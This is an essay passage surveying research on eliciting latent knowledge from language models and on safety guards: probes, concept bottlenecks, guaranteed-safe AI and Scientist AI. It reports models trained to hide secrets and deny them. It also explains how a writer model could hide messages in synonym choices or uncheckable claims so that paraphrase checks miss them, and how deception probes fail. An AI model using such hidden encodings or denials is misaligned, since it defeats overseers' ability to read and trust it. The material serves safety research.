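Alex Mallen and colleagues ran a more direct test in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2024). They trained models to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the question and to answer correctly otherwise. They trained probes on the models' activations and measured how well the probes ranked true statements above false ones. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the difference between the models' truthful and untruthful answers, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe.

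Testing on the harder questions resembles ELK's vault problem, where people would also train a reporter on easy cases and use it on difficult ones. In the experiment, however, the researchers knew all the answers. The models had also learned to give those answers whenever Bob wasn't mentioned, so they probably represented the truth in a form that a probe could find. A predictor that had never been trained to answer in human terms might not represent it that way.

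Mallen and colleagues also tried flagging the untruthful answers as anomalies, with a score of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But in a later study, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) found that no detector worked across all models and tasks, though detectors did well on some tasks. They concluded that the technique might be useful when the stakes were low, but that both the detectors and the tests needed to improve before anyone relied on them for more. These detectors looked for unusual activations and didn't use the kind of explanation that the Alignment Research Center hoped to find.

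Fabien Roger and colleagues came closer to the vault scenario in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). They built four text datasets in which several measurements were meant to show whether an event had happened. In some examples all the measurements were positive because it had happened, and in others because something had tampered with them. Their methods for telling these cases apart beat simple alternatives on most of the datasets but made mistakes. The design is useful because the researchers could withhold the truth from the methods and use it only to score them. But they wrote or selected the examples, so people understood both the outcome and the kinds of tampering.

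### Models with secrets

More recent experiments deal with models that conceal what they know. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model, for example, gave advice suited to a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. Another language model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess the secret. Several techniques helped, including some that read the activations. One of the most effective needed no access to activations. The researchers wrote the first words of the model's reply and let the model continue.

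*Activation Oracles* (2025), by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, describes language models trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. These oracles could recover facts and harmful tendencies that researchers had trained into a model, even when the text that model was reading didn't mention them. Like a reporter, an activation oracle can answer different questions, so it is more flexible than a probe trained to detect one chosen property.

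An oracle also learns from questions with known answers. If it does well on them, it may have learned to read the activations, or it may have learned what people usually expect to be true. Secrets that the text doesn't hint at are a good test, because an oracle can't guess them from the text. But the researchers planted these secrets and could check every guess, and the secrets used ordinary concepts, such as a user's gender. The experiments test whether methods can get past a model's denials, not whether they can translate a concept that people lack or confirm a fact that people can't check.

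### Does a text mean what it seems to mean?

A natural-language autoencoder might seem to avoid the need for known answers. One model, the writer, describes a set of activations in words. Another, the reader, sees only the words and tries to reconstruct the activations. If h stands for the original activations, W for the writer and R for the reader, training tries to reduce the error

‖h − R(W(h))‖²

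Nobody has to label the activations. If the reader reconstructs them accurately, the text must contain a lot of information about them, but it may not describe what the model was thinking.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the writer and reader could be using words differently from people. Suppose the writer swaps "safe" and "stolen" in its text, and the reader swaps them back before reconstructing the activations. If s is the swap, the reader now computes R(s(s(W(h)))), which equals R(W(h)) because swapping twice changes nothing. The error is unchanged, so the same score is possible even when the text would lead people to believe the opposite of the truth.

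Developers can make such a swap unlikely by starting with language models that already use English normally. But training only for reconstruction doesn't reward the two models for keeping to normal usage, so their language could drift, as the language of Lee, Cho and Kiela's agents did.

A model can also hide information in its wording. If a text has 50 places where the writer can choose between two synonyms, those choices can distinguish 2⁵⁰ cases, about a quadrillion, without changing what the text means to a person. In its contest, the Alignment Research Center used such hidden messages as a counterexample to proposals that rewarded a reporter for helping a second model guess the predictor's activations. Researchers could test for this by having someone paraphrase the text before the reader sees it. If the reconstruction gets much worse, some of the information was in the wording.

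The Center also described a kind of hidden message that would survive paraphrasing, in which the writer encodes information in claims that people can't check. In the vault, if the camera shows a diamond and people can't tell whether anyone has tampered with the camera, "the camera is working" and "the camera has been tampered with" both fit what they see. The writer and reader could use the choice between these statements to convey something else, such as whether one of the activations is high or low. A careful paraphrase would keep the claim, so the reconstruction would still be accurate.

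A stronger test is to change the text and see how the predictions change. Researchers could replace "the camera is working" with "the camera has been tampered with", reconstruct the activations from the edited text, and put them back into the predictor. If it then predicts what a tampered camera would show, the words have at least some of their ordinary meaning for the predictor. But researchers can only run this test if they know what a tampered camera would show. They know this for crude tampering, but not for a method that depends on physics nobody understands.

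## Can safety rules be enforced on a model whose concepts differ from ours?

Developers who can't confirm what a model reports could add a guard that checks each action the model proposes and blocks the dangerous ones. This doesn't require trusting the model, but the guard's rules depend on concepts just as a goal does. The guard can enforce "do no harm to the patient" only if it can compute harm from the variables in the world model it uses to predict what a treatment will do.

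Suppose a hospital forbids any treatment that would leave a patient with more than a 15% chance of pneumonia. The guard predicts the effects of treatments with the machine's model, which has no variable for pneumonia but does have factor 17. The doctor's old diagnoses show that 70% of patients with a high factor 17 had pneumonia, as did 7.5% of those with a middling one and none of those with a low one. The guard therefore calculates

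P(pneumonia) = 0.70 · P(high) + 0.075 · P(middling)

The machine proposes a new drug and predicts that a patient who takes it has a 10% chance of a high factor 17 and an 80% chance of a middling one. The guard calculates the risk of pneumonia as 10% × 70% + 80% × 7.5% = 13% and approves the drug. But the drug weakens the immune system, so 20% of patients with a middling factor get pneumonia when they take it, and the real risk is 10% × 70% + 80% × 20% = 23%. The guard's mistake was to use the 7.5%, which was an average over patients who had never taken the drug. The forecast of factor 17 and the arithmetic were both correct.

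### Guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a three-part safeguard that doesn't require understanding how the AI works internally. A world model predicts what will happen if the AI produces a given output. A safety specification uses that model's variables to state precisely which outcomes the system must avoid. A verifier then proves that the output meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

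Any such guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000.

Engineers can write the world model by hand for a system such as an aircraft controller. For more complex systems, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write it as a program, or that a network could learn a range of possible causal theories from data. They rank a trained simulator that nobody can read near the bottom for safety, causal models that human experts have fully audited higher, and models proved to be sound simplifications of physics higher still. Requiring an audit avoids ontology mismatch by allowing only world models that people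 can read. One suggested check for learned theories is whether they can be translated into natural language and back with little error. As with natural-language autoencoders, an accurate round trip doesn't prove that the words have their usual meanings.

The specification raises the same problem. People can write some simple rules by hand. In a more flexible version, the rule is a logical formula, but uninterpreted neural networks determine which physical states count as "harm". The verifier would then prove that the states the networks classify as harm are unlikely, but not that the classification is correct. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague, and that a measure that normally tracks harm may stop doing so once a capable system optimises against it. In one of their examples, a medical agent has a world model of the human body and its environment. Its specification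 requires precise diagnoses and effective treatments, which are a doctor's concepts, and the example doesn't explain how to find them among the model's variables.

### Critics and replies

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal methods to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed, and software accounts for only about 20% of the risk in such missions. He also argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a body of some 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that formal verification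 only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the world model matches reality.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the original proposal, argues that a world model can be imprecise as long as it errs on the side of caution. Such a model, called a sound over-approximation, allows for everything that could happen and perhaps some things that couldn't. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, for example, a checker could compare each viral protein with each protein on the surface of human cells and reject the virus if any pair might let it enter a cell. This wouldn't require simulating a human body, but it would also rule out some useful gene therapies.

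The same method would have stopped the dangerous drug, but it would have blocked a harmless treatment too. Suppose the doctor can establish only upper limits on how many patients will have pneumonia under any treatment: 90% of those with a high factor 17, 25% of those with a middling one, and none of those with a low one. From these limits, the guard calculates a risk of up to 0.09 + 0.20 = 29% for the drug and blocks it. But factor 17 is high in 10% of ordinary patients and middling in 40%, so the guard calculates a risk of up to 0.09 + 0.10 = 19% for a sugar pill and blocks that too, although the real risk is 10%. The less precisely we can translate the machine's variables into ours, the more harmless actions a cautious guard has to block. Someone also has to establish the limits, which are themselves claims about pneumonia.

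The reply also points out that a guard may not need a full account of harm. For instance, an advanced controller could run a power grid as long as the verifier showed at every step that a simpler backup controller could still return the grid to a safe state. Engineers and machines can agree on what voltage and temperature mean. The author concedes that the approach suits fields that science understands well, but not chatbots or problems that depend on what particular people do. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology.

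Dalrymple and colleagues give a more general answer to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. That seems right, but the model could exist only inside the AI, in variables that no human expert could audit.

### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme funded by the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would use scientific world models and proofs to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents.

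The programme has since changed direction. Nora Ammann, who succeeded David Dalrymple as its director, set out the new plan in May 2026. She explains in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for writing and checking formal models, because AI had advanced faster than expected. She also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency also dropped a planned funding round for systems that combine software with physical processes, and made cybersecurity the priority. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

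Cybersecurity is an urgent problem, and ontology mismatch matters least there. The rule "nobody can log in without the right password" refers to variables that already exist in the program, so they don't have to be found in a learned model. Formal methods have a good record in this field. Ammann cites seL4, the verified core of an operating system, which was among the components that withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter. Success in cybersecurity would show that AI can greatly reduce the work of producing proofs, but it would not show that anyone can specify harm to a patient.

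Ammann's plan does include work on concepts. Researchers are looking for a "meta-ontology", a common foundation for combining different kinds of model, such as differential equations and electronic circuits. People would still have to decide which variables in a combined model represent harm. As AI takes over the proofs, Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so the programme is also developing ways for people to audit them. For instance, an AI assistant could search for counterexamples, and might flag that the 7.5% may not hold for drugs that weaken the immune system.

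### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes training an AI whose latent variables are statements that people can read, instead of having people write the world model. This Scientist AI would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. One part would generate theories that might explain the data, and another, the inference machine, would use those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. Used as a guard, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if that chance was too high.

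Bengio and colleagues expect the theories to be interpretable because training would favour theories that are short, involve few causes at a time and take little computation to use. Quantum physics describes every molecule, but the calculations for large molecules take too much computation, so the system would use chemistry for these and biology for still larger systems. As in Wentworth's argument, limited computing power is a good reason to expect the system to use summaries, but a weaker reason to expect it to use the same ones we do. The shortest theory of some illness might use factor 112, which medicine has no name for. Bengio and colleagues would include all existing human theories among the candidates, so the system would consider human concepts, but it wouldn't necessarily prefer them.

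They accept that many of the system's answers won't be interpretable even if its theories are. A physicist, for example, knows the laws that govern flowing water but guesses intuitively where a splash will land. Users could ask the system to justify any part of an explanation in more detail.

Their plan for ELK is to separate "someone wrote X" from "X is true". If a surgeon's notes record that a patient consented, the system would treat as fact only that the surgeon wrote this. Whether the patient consented would be a latent variable that, like the surgeon's intentions, might have caused him to write it. LawZero, the non-profit organisation that Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, has built this idea into how it prepares training data. According to *The Case for Scientist AI*, LawZero enters direct measurements, the outputs of computer code and proven theorems as facts, and everything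 else as acts of communication, noting who said it and in what context.

This removes one reason for a model to become a human simulator, because training no longer treats what people write as true. But no instrument measures consent, so it would never appear among the facts. The surgeon's notes and a signed form would fit real and apparent consent equally well. The system would have to learn the difference between truth and appearance from thermometer readings and theorems, then apply it to consent, and no training example could confirm that it had done so correctly.

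Bengio and colleagues would make the guard more cautious when its estimates are uncertain. If the limit is a 1% chance of harm, the guard should block an action with an estimated chance of 0.5% when the true figure could be as high as 3%. This range allows for errors due to limited computing power, but even a narrow range could be misleading if the system's concept of harm differed from ours.

LawZero's *The Scientist AI* describes a later design in which a neutral estimator checks the work of the part that generates ideas. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources to help train and evaluate the core components at scale. The announcement describes this training and evaluation as future work, so it is still unclear whether a preference for short theories will produce readable ones in a large system.

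### Concept bottlenecks

Developers can also force a network to use human concepts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines a concept bottleneck model as two functions, one after the other:

ĉ = g(x), then ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here g turns an input x into scores ĉ for a list of named concepts, and f predicts ŷ from those scores alone. For a chest X-ray, g might produce scores for "fluid in the lungs" and "enlarged heart", and f would turn them into a diagnosis. A doctor could correct a wrong score and see how the diagnosis changed. A guard could apply rules written in terms of these concepts.

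Unfortunately, a network can pass extra information through the named variables, which researchers call concept leakage. Suppose half of the patients have a fever and half will recover, and the two are unrelated. The network gives these scores for "fever":

| | Will recover | Won't recover |
|---|---|---|
| Fever | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| No fever | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Counting a score above 0.5 as a fever gives the right answer for every patient. But the network's exact score also provides 1 bit of information about recovery, which is enough to determine who will recover, even though having a fever is unrelated to recovery. If the doctor corrects a score from 0.90 to 0.95 because she is more certain of the fever, the network's prediction about recovery will also change.

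*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls this task leakage, and defines it by the inequality

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

where I is the information that one variable provides about another, Cᵢ is the true value of a concept, Ĉᵢ is the network's version and Y is the correct answer to the task. A variable can also leak information about other concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which a model identifies a picture as male by encoding the name of a basketball team in the variable labelled "young". Leakage doesn't make predictions worse, so developers may not notice it.

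*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares leakage in four designs. The scores show how much more information the network's concepts carry than the true ones do, and zero means no leakage:

| Design | Extra information about the answer | Extra information about other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Several numbers per concept (CEM) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probability distribution per concept (ProbCBM) | 0.108 | 0.041 |
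| Energy-based model (ECBM) | 0.002 | 0.000 |

These figures come from a single training run for each design, so the smaller differences may not mean much. The energy-based model's leakage is near zero because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so a guard that monitored those concepts would have little information about how the model reached its answer. Leakage is also hard to measure. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure that detected the expected trends in artificial data, but its stability depended on the classifier used to estimate the information.

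The simplest remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before the network uses it, which would erase the hidden information in the fever scores. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an improvised version of the information bottleneck, a more general method that trains a variable to keep only what it needs to represent its concept. The paper also warns that using several numbers per concept, a change meant to make bottleneck models more accurate, tends to increase leakage. Other designs deliberately let information bypass the concepts. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, restricting such a model to its named concepts can make it much less accurate.

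An ontology mismatch would cause this kind of pressure. If factor 112 helps to predict who recovers but isn't on the list of concepts, training will reward the network for encoding it in a variable such as "fever". Developers who prevent the leak lose whatever accuracy factor 112 added. But a list can also omit ordinary concepts, such as the name of a basketball team, so leakage alone isn't evidence that a network has concepts that people lack.

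### Probes as guards

Probes take fewer resources than other kinds of guard because developers can add them to a network they have already trained. Much of the recent work on probes is about detecting deception. Researchers usually report AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive response higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 0.5.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for linear probes that detect deceptive responses. When they set the probe to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, it caught 95–99% of the deceptive ones, but they didn't consider it a robust defence. If only one response in a thousand were deceptive, about ten of every eleven alarms would be false.

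A probe may also have learned something other than deception. *Rift* (2026) describes probes trained on a small language model's lies and honest answers about 12 facts in one subject. A probe trained on geography distinguished lies from honest answers perfectly in science and history. But the paper warns that the probe may have learned the shared format of the lies, and that training it on one format and testing it on another would be a stricter test.

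Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that deception probes scoring above 0.96 on standard tests became very unreliable when the style of the text changed. Training them on examples in many styles raised their average score to 0.979–0.983 on styles they hadn't seen, at both model sizes tested. Kumar concludes that the failures came from narrow training data and not from a basic limitation of the models. This is encouraging because it suggests that the models represent something common to lies told in different styles.

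A probe that detects deception in a new style may still miss a new kind of deception. People use the word "deception" for false statements, misleading selections of true ones, and promises the speaker doesn't intend to keep. If a network represents these separately and has no variable that covers all three, a probe trained on false statements could miss the other two. Developers can test for this only with kinds of deception they can recognise and label.

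### What each guard assumes

| Guard | What it assumes about ontology mismatch | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed-safe AI | People can link the variables of an audited world model to the harm they want to prevent | Expert work on each field, and useful actions blocked out of caution |
| Scientist AI | The best short theories use statements that people understand, even about things no instrument can measure | More computation, and useful actions blocked when estimates are uncertain |
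| Concept bottleneck | A list of human concepts includes nearly everything the task requires | Accuracy, wherever the list leaves something out |
| Probe | The network already represents the human category in a form that carries over to new cases | Very little apart from false alarms |

Dalrymple and colleagues expect developers to reuse world models and specifications for many AI systems, which would spread the expense of developing them. But Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will ever match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If it can't, companies would be tempted to use machine learning even though it is less safe.

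A bottleneck model has to express all its reasoning in human concepts. The other guards need much less translation because they only have to recognise the harm. The machine could use all 200 of its unnamed factors to predict whether a patient's heart will stop, and a guard could check the prediction against a rule about heartbeats, which both the doctor and the machine can observe. A rule against operating without consent is much harder to enforce, because the guard needs a variable for consent itself.

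Using several guards would help if they failed in different cases. Two independent guards that each miss 5% of harmful actions would both miss only 0.25%. But if both learned what "consent" means from the same doctors' notes, they would probably be wrong about the same patients.
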